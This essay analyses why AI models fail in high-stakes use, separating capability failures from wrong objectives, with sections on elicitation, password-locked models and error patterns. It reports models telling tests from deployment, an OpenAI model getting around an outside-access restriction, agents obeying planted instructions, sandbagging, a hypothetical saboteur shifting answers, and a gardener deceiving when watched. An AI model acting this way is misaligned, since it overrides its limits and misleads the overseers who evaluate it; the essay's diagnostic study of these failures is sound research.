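# Capability or Objective: Why AI Models Fail When the Stakes Are High

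## What could explain a failure when the stakes rise?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behavior comes mainly from examples and feedback rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers first train the model with an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, until its outputs score well on some measure. The scores that steer this process are called the training signal. Developers then test the model on tasks they choose and, if the results satisfy them, deploy it (put it to use). Some models do well at every step but fail once their actions have serious consequences. Such a model may lack an ability that the new situation demands, or it may have the ability but act toward something its designers did not intend. These two kinds of failure can look alike from the outside, but they need different fixes.

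### Training, testing and the gap between them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it tries out responses and receives a numerical reward, often from a second model that imitates human ratings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) analyzes models trained this way and assumes, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment begins. In practice, developers keep updating their models, but each version is deployed with what it has learned up to that point.

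The situations a model meets in use will differ somewhat from those it was trained or tested on, a difference called distribution shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of why this causes trouble. Training searches for a setting of the model's parameters that scores well on the training data. Two settings may both score well there and still act differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases (the built-in leanings of the model and the learning algorithm) and partly on luck, such as the random values from which the parameters start. Both would also pass a test that draws on the same kinds of situations as the training.

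### What high stakes change

A deployment is high-stakes if a single failure in it can do serious or irreversible harm. Any harm comes after the model produces its output, so the stakes can affect that output only through what the model observes. Suppose a language model receives identical requests to cancel a payment, with identical histories, once in a demonstration and once from a bank's live system. Its possible answers and their probabilities will be the same both times because its input is the same.

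Some failures that seem to be caused by high stakes are ordinary errors that now have serious consequences. Suppose a model makes a certain grave error in one of every 1,000 runs on average, independently each time. A test of 500 runs has about a 61 percent chance of showing no such error, and 10,000 runs in use will produce about ten. Hardly anyone worries about these errors while a person checks every output. Once the outputs take effect without that check, the same ten errors cause ten accidents, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. If the error rate does rise, the inputs must have changed.

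A prompt can reveal that the stakes are high by mentioning real patients, and a test can reveal that they are low by looking artificial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. A model that can tell the difference can also behave better or worse in deployment than it does in tests.

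Probably more often, the inputs change because high-stakes situations differ from tests in other ways. They are rare, and nobody can safely stage the worst of them. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with advanced systems that could escape human control. Developers have to make these systems behave safely in situations where a failure would be catastrophic, but can train and test them only in situations where it would not be. He does not think this is hopeless in itself. People are rightly confident that a close friend would not kill them, even though they have never tested the friend, and a model needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually encounter. But a shortage of data makes the problem worse. If a task takes months, developers may be able to run it only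 a few times, which gives them far too few examples to train on.

Task length can also explain a failure, since a model that works for days has many more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behavior that the existing evaluations had missed, paused access, and wrote new evaluations based on the failures. OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the admission is unflattering, which gives it some weight.

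High-stakes work also tends to be harder to check. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that takes many complicated actions in a field its overseers do not understand well. During training, overseers who cannot recognize a bad result may also reward it.

Incentives can also explain a failure. A deadline, a threat or a blocked route can make a forbidden shortcut useful for the assigned task, and a model has no reason to take that shortcut in tests that lack such features. Real tasks may also contain conflicting demands. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model got around a restriction on outside access to follow the benchmark's rules. It may have had the wrong objective, or it may have misjudged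 which instruction took precedence.

### Three causes

In a capability failure, the model could not do the intended task in the setting where it failed. But a model may fail by default at something it would do well with a better prompt, so Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. They call this definition provisional. By any definition, success on hard problems is poor evidence of success on easy ones. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science still struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Trouble recovering from errors might go unnoticed in a short test and cause serious problems in a long deployment.

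An objective failure is one in which the model could do the intended task but acts toward something else. It can come from a misspecified objective, which is a training signal that rewards something other than what the designers wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes misspecification as a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented, or "rewarding A, while hoping for B", an old phrase from the study of organizations. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the example of a health-care screening system that developers trained to predict what patients would cost. Unequal access to care meant that less money went to Black patients, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients even where they had more chronic illnesses. The system may have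 predicted cost quite well, but the people relying on it wanted to know about need.

This kind of failure does not require a distribution shift. The signal was wrong from the start of training, and carefully comparing costs with illnesses could have revealed the error before anyone used the system.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to catch because the training signal is correct for the cases it covers. The model learns a goal that fits the signal throughout training but departs from it in new situations. Shah and colleagues use the term when a model in a new setting has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior fits some other goal instead. In their definition, behavior fits a goal if one can view it as doing some task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or have any desire to reach it.

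Kenton and colleagues count behavior under distribution shift as another kind of misspecification, because the designer failed to say what the system should do in unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues (Kenton is an author of both papers) prefer to call the training signal in such cases underspecified, since the feedback was right but several goals were compatible with it. Their usage is more helpful for diagnosis because it separates signals that an engineer could have found to be wrong by inspecting the rewards from signals in which every reward was correct.

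### An agent that follows the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues illustrate both kinds of breakdown with a single agent, MEDAL-ADR, which another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape full of obstacles and must visit colored spheres in a set order. This order is chosen at random at the start of each episode and is not given to the agent. The agent receives a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received.

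During training, the agent often had a guide, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the route and continue alone. Training also included a side exercise in predicting where the bot was, but the agent's rewards came only from its own visits to spheres, not from following the bot. The reward signal was therefore correct by the usual standard.

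The researchers then flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure because the skills it had learned in training no longer worked on the flipped view.

With the view restored, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent easily followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another. An agent with the intended goal would presumably have followed at first, noticed the penalty, and begun to explore for itself. This one kept following and scored far below a policy of random moves. Standing still or wandering would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. The agent did so badly because it could navigate well, which it could not do when its view was flipped.

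This is goal misgeneralization if the agent had learned to follow its partner rather than to find the right order. In training, both goals led to the same behavior. The agent clearly still navigates well, but it is less clear whether it could have worked out the correct order without a trustworthy guide. Shah and colleagues argue from the setup that, because the agent's observations included the penalties, noticing the mistake was straightforward "in principle". This shows that the agent had the information, but not that it had the skill to use it.

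### Cases that do not sort neatly

Outside a simulation, researchers can't find the cause of a failure by swapping one bot for another. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained mostly innocent questions, on which the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. That would make the failure a case of goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded this answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues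 don't settle on an explanation, and Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use the case in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, to show how hard it can be to tell goal misgeneralization from faulty feedback.

A model may also misread its situation. A model with a sound goal and enough technical skill might still delete a live database because it believes the database is a copy. Such errors seem to be common. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed runs by twelve models that had to work out what a task really required. In 72 of them, the model mishandled the evidence about the requirements, for instance by replacing a rule the project had documented with one of its own. Another 24 runs collapsed because the model issued malformed commands or used up its budget. Small open models tended to collapse before they got as far as working out what the task required.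 The audit assigned each run one primary cause, though the failures may have had more than one.

A failure can also have mixed causes. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A model that breaks a prohibition because it has lost track of it looks, from outside, like a model that disregards prohibitions. When OpenAI trained the model to remember better, it stayed within its instructions for longer, so at least part of what looked like a problem of objectives was a problem of memory. Similarly, Hadshar reports a researcher's view that it is a matter of judgment whether language models' false statements come from a flawed training objective or from inability. Some failures may also serve no goal at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this possibility with the systematic pursuit of a wrong goal.

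### Why the diagnosis matters

Making a model more capable may not prevent failures under high stakes if its objective is wrong. Ngo and colleagues show why, using an agent that plans with two learned parts: a world model, which predicts what state will follow from each action, and a reward model, which scores the predicted states. The agent compares possible plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted score. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures, because the agent would make fewer mistakes about what its actions lead to. But suppose the reward model has a systematic bias, so that its score is *r* + *b*, where *r* is what the designers value and *b* is the error. Better predictions then help the agent find plans that are high in *b* just as much as plans that are high in *r*.

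Such a planner might schedule maintenance at a chemical plant, using a reward model that gives too much weight to keeping the plant running and too little to inspections. While its predictions are poor, its schedules will be bad in many ways and the engineers will not trust them. Once its predictions are accurate, it can find the schedule that keeps the plant running longest, by putting off inspections.

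Ngo and colleagues offer the argument as an aid to intuition. Nobody can point to one component of a language model that predicts the world and another that scores it, and they regard it as an open question how far such networks plan toward internally represented goals. The argument does establish that greater competence need not bring a better objective, and there is some evidence that in current systems it doesn't. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents by planting some instructions that belonged to the task and others that did not. Agents often carried out both. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability but comparatively low task alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment was much closer to its capability. The two scores did not rise together, although obeying a stray instruction is far less serious than causing a catastrophe.

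Each cause has a different remedy. A capability failure calls for more training, better tools or a stronger model, and a company that finds one may reasonably wait for the next version. If the objective is misspecified, more training on the same signal reinforces the wrong lesson, so someone has to fix the signal. For goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training, including situations where the intended goal and its rivals would lead to different behavior. The sphere-visiting agent, for example, would practice with a wider range of partners, some of them unreliable. But developers must guess in advance which kind of variety will matter. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) draws a related distinction between harms from misdirected competence and harms from incompetence. It argues that guarding against different threats forces trade-offs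 between the ideals that researchers pursue under the name of alignment.

The damage a failure causes is a poor guide to which remedy applies. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a system with the right aims may cause harm by accident, and one with the wrong aims may happen to cause none. If investigators take every bad outcome as proof of a bad objective, their diagnosis fits any failure and so explains none. They need to know what the model could have done in the same situation, which they can't infer from the size of the loss.

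## How can one show that a failing model could have done the task?

When a customer-service representative doesn't answer a question, the caller usually can't tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has orders from the employer to withhold it. Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, gives this example in *What is the alignment problem?*. He calls a system misaligned if it does the intended task less well than it could. To show that a failing system is misaligned, one therefore has to prove that it could have done the task, which Leike thinks is generally very hard.

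People investigating a model have some advantages over the caller. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one word and ask again, or train a copy and see how quickly it improves. But they need a definition of capability that such experiments can test.

### Definitions an experimenter can use

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a study of OpenAI's Codex, a language model tuned on public code, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) proposed two ways to show that a model is capable of a task. The first is to bring the skill out with a technique that doesn't add it, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the model saw in pretraining. The second is to show that the model can do another task that requires the skill. For instance, a model that can summarize a French contract accurately must be able to read French.

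When a user would prefer output A but a model produces B, Chen and colleagues call the model misaligned if it can produce A and can also tell situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B. They offer this as a sufficient condition and admit that it has problems.

Shah and colleagues based their "quickly tuned" definition of capability on that of Chen and colleagues, but they don't list the ability to tell what the user wants as a separate requirement. The omission matters in one of their own examples. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" After the user answered "6", it correctly gave 8.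 So Gopher could add, and including one sample with no unknowns in the prompt would probably have stopped it from asking needless questions. That makes it capable under the definition of Shah and colleagues. Under the definition of Chen and colleagues, one would also have to show that Gopher could tell an expression that calls for a question from one that doesn't. This is probably easy to show for arithmetic, but may not be for an agent that has to work out whether a database is live.

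### Code that copies its bugs

Chen and colleagues tested their definition on Codex with 158 short programming problems. Each problem came with a description of what the program should do, a correct solution and tests for checking solutions. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a second solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a mistyped character. They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems in three versions, one with three correct solved examples, one with three buggy examples and one with no examples. The examples came from the 30 problems and never included the one Codex had to solve. Some prompts also told Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

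Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, which was wider in larger models. The bugs were in solutions to other problems, so they did not make the new problem harder, and the model's results after correct examples showed what it could do. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned.

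The likely reason is that Codex had learned to predict the next piece of text. In public code, mistakes tend to follow mistakes, so a model that predicts well will continue bad code with more bad code. Larger models are presumably better at detecting this pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that the larger Codex models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. As an invented example, a small model might solve 10 percent of problems after correct examples and 8 percent after buggy ones, while a large model solves 30 and 20 percent. A user with buggy code would still be better off with the large model, although it falls further short of what it could do.

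The buggy examples may have confused the model so much that it could not write good code, which would make the failure one of capability. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen a common kind of bug.

Their reply would not work for every experiment with bugs. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bugs into the unfinished program that the model had to complete. On one set of problems, models completed 41.1 to 54.9 percent of the programs correctly without the bugs, depending on the model, and 0.5 to 3.1 percent with them. To succeed with a bug present, a model had to notice it and find a way around it, and the clean version of the task did not test either skill. The models often wrote the same completions as they had without the bug. In other cases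 they may have reacted to the bug and still failed to get around it. Missing skill explains these results at least as well as a wrong objective does, so even a large drop does not show which was the cause.

The weaker part of the Codex argument is the claim that the model could tell what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues assumed that someone could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction to write correct code, but they did not report doing so. The assumption is plausible, but half of their definition depends on it.

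Others doubted that "misalignment" was the right word. When Rohin Shah praised the experiment in his Alignment Newsletter, a commenter objected that Codex had been trained to continue the text, so the behavior was intended. Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, regardless of what it had been trained to do, and that by the commenter's standard no badly chosen reward would count as misalignment either. He also denied having said that Codex had goals of its own, and explained that he meant only that nothing in it was directed at helping the user. Shah's answer seems right as a diagnosis. If the training signal rewards likely code and the user wants correct code, the signal is misspecified, however obvious that is once someone has pointed it out.

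### From a better prompt to light tuning

Most failures have no matching experiment like the one on Codex, so investigators have to draw the skill out themselves, which is called elicitation. They should first check that the model fails consistently. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording, an unlucky generation or a program that misread the model's reply. It recommends looking for weak results across groups of similar cases.

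The easiest step is then to try a better prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it responds well across typical examples of a task, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the skill is not reasonable. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Those models evidently had more knowledge than they showed these users, and removing one sentence from the prompt was enough to reveal it.

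If no prompt works, investigators can let the model try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which rises quickly with *k* even when *p* is small. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a version of Codex with extra tuning solved 29 percent of a set of programming problems on the first try. When the researchers drew 100 attempts per problem and used the tests to pick one, it solved 78 percent.

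If the model had had a 29 percent chance of solving each problem, 100 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. So the first-try score must average over problems that the model solves often and others that it almost never solves. When the researchers selected the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of using the tests, the score was 45 percent. For a third of the problems, then, the model had written a correct program but its probabilities did not rank that program first. A company with good tests can use this hidden ability, but a hospital can't, because it can't give a patient 100 treatments and keep the one that works.

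Repeated attempts also let a model succeed by guessing. If a task has five possible answers, a random guesser will hit the right one at least once in 20 attempts about 99 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning, deals with this by setting two thresholds for the probability of success on a problem. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible. Above the upper one, the model solves the problem reliably enough to rule out lucky guesses. Results vary most on the problems in between. For high-stakes work, the upper threshold is the one that matters, and it should probably be strict. But if the question is whether a model could do something dangerous, one success in 100 may already be too many.

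The next step is to show the model some good answers, either in the prompt or through light fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about what it proves if the model then succeeds. Chen and colleagues and Shah and colleagues count a skill that appears after a little fine-tuning as one the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues count only skills that a prompt could bring out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills between models, distinguishes latent capabilities from absent ones. Prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out latent capabilities, while absent ones require explicit training. Light fine-tuning is hard to place in this distinction because it is a kind of training, and with enough examples it can teach almost anything. Success after a few examples is better evidence that the model already had the skill than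 success after many, but it isn't obvious how few the examples must be.

### Models with a locked skill

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning recovers a skill that a model is known to have. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when it was given the password. This comparison isn't possible when researchers only suspect that a model has a skill.

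Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize. Training on one kind of problem usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each kind had its own password.

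The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that model but often stayed far below their own best, however many examples they saw. The researchers pointed out that this weakened a conclusion Anthropic had drawn about Claude 3. Anthropic had looked for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking by fine-tuning Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, but the earlier version may have been too weak for its demonstrations to bring out those skills.

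Sometimes nobody can supply a good demonstration, but people can still recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this situation by using reinforcement learning to reward the locked models for correct answers. The method recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely answered correctly, so there was little to reward. It recovered no skill from a model locked into producing random text.

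These results date from 2024 and come from small models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, and the lock was fairly simple. Small models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. Because the researchers had specifically trained the strong behavior before hiding it, they warned that naturally hidden skills may depend on context in more complicated ways and be harder to reach. The experiment shows that light tuning can reveal a skill that ordinary prompts miss, but not how often tuning will succeed on a model that nobody has locked.

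### Did the tuning find the skill or teach it?

In the password experiments, the researchers knew that the model had the skill. People investigating a real failure don't know this, so they may teach a model a skill and think they have elicited one it already had. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency, and the model gets 60 percent of them right. The developers fine-tune a copy on 50 expert demonstrations, and the copy gets 92 percent of new patients right. The original model may have been able to judge urgency all along, as the developers would like to conclude, or the demonstrations may have taught the copy to do it.

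To check, the researchers give the same 50 demonstrations to a comparison model of similar size and design whose training data contained almost no medicine. It starts at 20 percent, the score expected from guessing among five levels. If it rises only to 35 percent, the demonstrations have removed less than one-fifth of its errors, compared with four-fifths of the first model's. The demonstrations then can't have taught much by themselves, and the first model most likely already had most of the skill.

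If the comparison model rises to 88 percent, the conclusion no longer follows, because the demonstrations can teach the task almost from scratch and the first model may have learned it from them too. Its original score of 60 percent still shows that it had some ability, but not that it could have reached 92 percent.

The comparison can mislead if the comparison model is a slow learner in general, because it will then stay near 35 percent whatever the demonstrations contain. The developers should therefore first check that it learns other new tasks about as fast as the first model does. They could also leave all children out of the demonstrations and then test both models on children. Improvement on cases unlike the demonstrations is easier to explain if the model already had the skill.

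Even the favorable result does not establish an objective failure. The original model may have judged the patients correctly but used a different urgency scale from the hospital's, and the demonstrations may have taught it the hospital's scale. The developers could test this by writing that scale into the original model's prompt. If that alone brings it to 90 percent, the model had the medical skill but didn't know the hospital's scale.

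### Good at the parts, worse at the whole

Elicitation compares a model with an improved version of itself. Another method is to test a model on each step of a task separately and estimate from the results how well it should do on the whole task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the highest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height.

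A model can rank blocks by height more accurately if it measures each one repeatedly. If one block is 8 centimeters high and another is 8.5, a model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about one time in three. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces the error rate to about 4 percent.

The researchers separately asked each model just to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem highest. This told them how high the model's towers would be if it measured as well during the building task as it did when measuring was all it had to do. They define goal-directedness as

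(*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*)

where *A* is the model's actual average result, *B* is the result of choosing at random and *C* is the simulated result with full use of its skills. If random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated ones 17 and the model's own 16.2 (invented figures), its score is 1.2 divided by 2, or 0.6. A model with poor skills can still score 1, because the formula compares it only with its own best.

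Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers could not be sure they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the larger task did not explain the drop.

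The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its measuring skill allowed.

This is good evidence that those models left skills unused, but it is less clear that they had a different objective. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. That would be a mild objective failure, and a developer might even want it. Or the models may have lacked a skill that no single step tests, such as planning how the steps fit together. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though on some tasks they needed a nudge to see that their first arrangement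 might not be the best. The study included no reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because the ones the researchers tried kept inventing the environment's replies. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a related method that does not depend on simulating an ideal performance. It measures a model's success on a step when the model has to work out the earlier steps itself, when it is given their correct results, and when it is given false ones. Suppose the triage model has to read a patient's chart before it assigns an urgency level. If its score rises sharply when it is given the correct readings, it could judge urgency but could not read the chart. If it still fails with the correct readings, the problem is in its judgment or in what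 it does with that judgment. Giving it false readings shows how much a mistake in one step affects the next.

### When a skill stays hidden

Successful elicitation can prove that a skill exists if the controls are good. Failed elicitation proves much less, because a prompt that nobody tried might have worked. An investigator can say only that the skill did not appear after a certain amount of effort with certain methods. A report on a serious failure should describe those methods, because failing to elicit a skill after fine-tuning on 500 expert answers is much stronger evidence that the skill is absent than failing with three prompts.

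An agent may fail at high-stakes work because it cannot recognize that the stakes are high. Suppose an agent always makes a backup before deleting real customer data if the prompt says the data is real, but skips the backup when the only sign is a server's name. Its success with the explicit prompt shows that it knows how to be careful. But that prompt also tells the agent what it had failed to notice, so, like the dictionary in the translation test, it may supply part of the skill under test. Without it, the agent may have been unable to tell that care was needed, which is why Chen and colleagues' extra condition is useful. Investigators can test recognition separately by giving the agent descriptions of systems and asking it to identify the live ones. If it does this badly, it has a capability problem. If it does this well and still deletes live data without a backup, a wrong objective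 becomes more likely.

A model might also hide a skill deliberately, which Greenblatt and colleagues call sandbagging. They mention that a developer could train a model to look harmless to auditors, much as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its cars, or that a capable model with aims of its own could recognize an evaluation and do badly on purpose. Their locked models reproduce the hidden skill but not the motive for hiding it, since the researchers chose what to hide and did not try to stop the fine-tuning from working. Their findings still suggest that reinforcement learning could fail to recover a skill if the model never gave a good answer, because there would be nothing to reward.

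Deliberate failure raises the question of which failures are evidence of inability. On an old philosophical analysis, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Philosophers have adapted this to machine-learning models by replacing trying with producing output that is best explained as directed at the task. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it produces such output. This disregards both correct answers reached by accident and failures on tasks the model wasn't attempting.

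One can test whether the triage model's output is directed at judging urgency by changing the input. The output should change when someone edits the patient's blood pressure to a dangerous value and stay the same when someone rewords the note without altering the medical facts. A model that marks everyone as urgent fails the blood-pressure test, so even its correct answers don't show whether it has medical skill.

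The test works well against accidents and shortcuts, but a clever saboteur could pass it. For example, a model could work out the correct urgency level and then report the next one down. It would react to the blood pressure, ignore the rewording and get almost every patient wrong, so an investigator might well conclude that it was trying and couldn't do the job. Its errors would all go in the same direction, though, which could give it away.

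## Can the pattern of errors reveal the cause?

Investigators often infer the cause of a model's errors from their pattern. This method is attractive because the only data it needs is a record of past runs, but it also depends on assumptions about what errors each possible cause would produce. For example, errors that all go in the same direction can suggest sabotage, because an honest but error-prone model would presumably err in both directions. But a triage model that had learned a different hospital's urgency scale could also err in one direction every time.

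### Any behavior fits any goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a general version of this problem arises when a machine tries to learn what people want from their behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches people and infers what reward they are pursuing. But people make systematic mistakes, so their behavior depends on both a reward function and a planner, and the machine can observe neither. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number. The planner turns a reward function into behavior, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If we describe an AI model in the same way, an objective failure is a fault in its reward function, and a capability failure is a fault in its planner.

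Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, there is some planner that turns that reward function into that behavior. Suppose an agent can either back up a database or skip the backup, and it always skips. To keep the example small, allow only two reward functions, one that favors backing up and one that favors skipping. A planner assigns an action to each of them, which makes four possible planners:

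| Planner | Agent values backups | Agent values skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action it values more | Backs up | Skips |
| Takes the action it values less | Skips | Backs up |
| Always skips | Skips | Skips |
| Always backs up | Backs up | Backs up |

Four of the eight combinations produce the observed skipping. In two of them the agent values backups, and in the other two it values skipping. If we initially considered all eight equally likely, we have now eliminated half of them but learned nothing about what the agent values. More generally, any reward function is consistent with the observed behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and simply produces that behavior, as "always skips" does.

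Watching the agent for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They also borrow a result about assistants that act without knowing the reward function. Whatever such an assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could. In the backup example, an assistant that settles on one action risks the whole loss, and one that tosses a coin loses half on average.

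Preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule out the absurd explanation that an agent takes the action it values less, although it does get around similar impossibility results elsewhere in machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behavior, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior. Three degenerate explanations come close to this minimum, since each adds only a little code to that program. The agent may want nothing and have a planner that just lists what it does. It may value exactly the actions it takes and always take the most valued one. Or it may hate exactly the actions it takes and always take the most hated one.

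The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer. The backup agent might value backups but mistake the live database for a copy, and a full account would have to specify which server names cause the mistake and how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person with this bias would include why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Adding two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planner, also turns any reasonable explanation into another of about the same length, in which the agent wants exactly the opposite and its planner works against that goal.

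Only part of this is proven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the argument assumes a language in which a few basic operations are short. The claim that the reasonable explanation is longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much people disagree, even with their own earlier judgments, about what is rational. The point about twins does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot be used to choose between a goal and its opposite.

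### What experiments add

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. Diagnosis may therefore still be possible under their result, but every diagnosis depends on such assumptions.

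Assumptions that work for people may not work for a language model. If a programmer writes good code on Monday and bad code on Tuesday, colleagues will suspect tiredness or perhaps spite. OpenAI's Codex roughly matched the quality of the code that came before its own, which hardly anyone would suspect a programmer of doing.

But people investigating a model have information that nobody has about a person. They may know what its training rewarded, and they can change its prompt or tune a copy of it. The theorem still technically applies to prompt experiments, because the model's response to every possible prompt is part of the behavior the observer is assumed to know already. Suppose the agent makes a backup as soon as its prompt mentions that the database is live. One could still insist that it values skipping the backup and that this sentence disrupts its planning. Ruling that out requires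 an assumption, which most people would accept, that a plain statement of fact changes what a model takes its situation to be but not its goal.

Tuning experiments can provide some information that is not in a model's behavior. How quickly a copy of the model learns depends on its parameters, so two models that behave identically may learn at different speeds. Interpreting these results also requires assumptions, such as that a few examples cannot teach a whole skill.

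### Deception and confusion

Whether a model's errors change when someone is watching can also help reveal their cause. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens full of native plants. The confused gardener, Alpha, has come to associate beauty with symmetry and bright colors, so it plants imported tulips in perfect hexagons and proudly explains why. The deceptive gardener, Beta, understands exactly what its owner wants, but its training has left it with the goal of saving effort, so it puts in native flowers when the owner visits and lets plain grass take over afterward.

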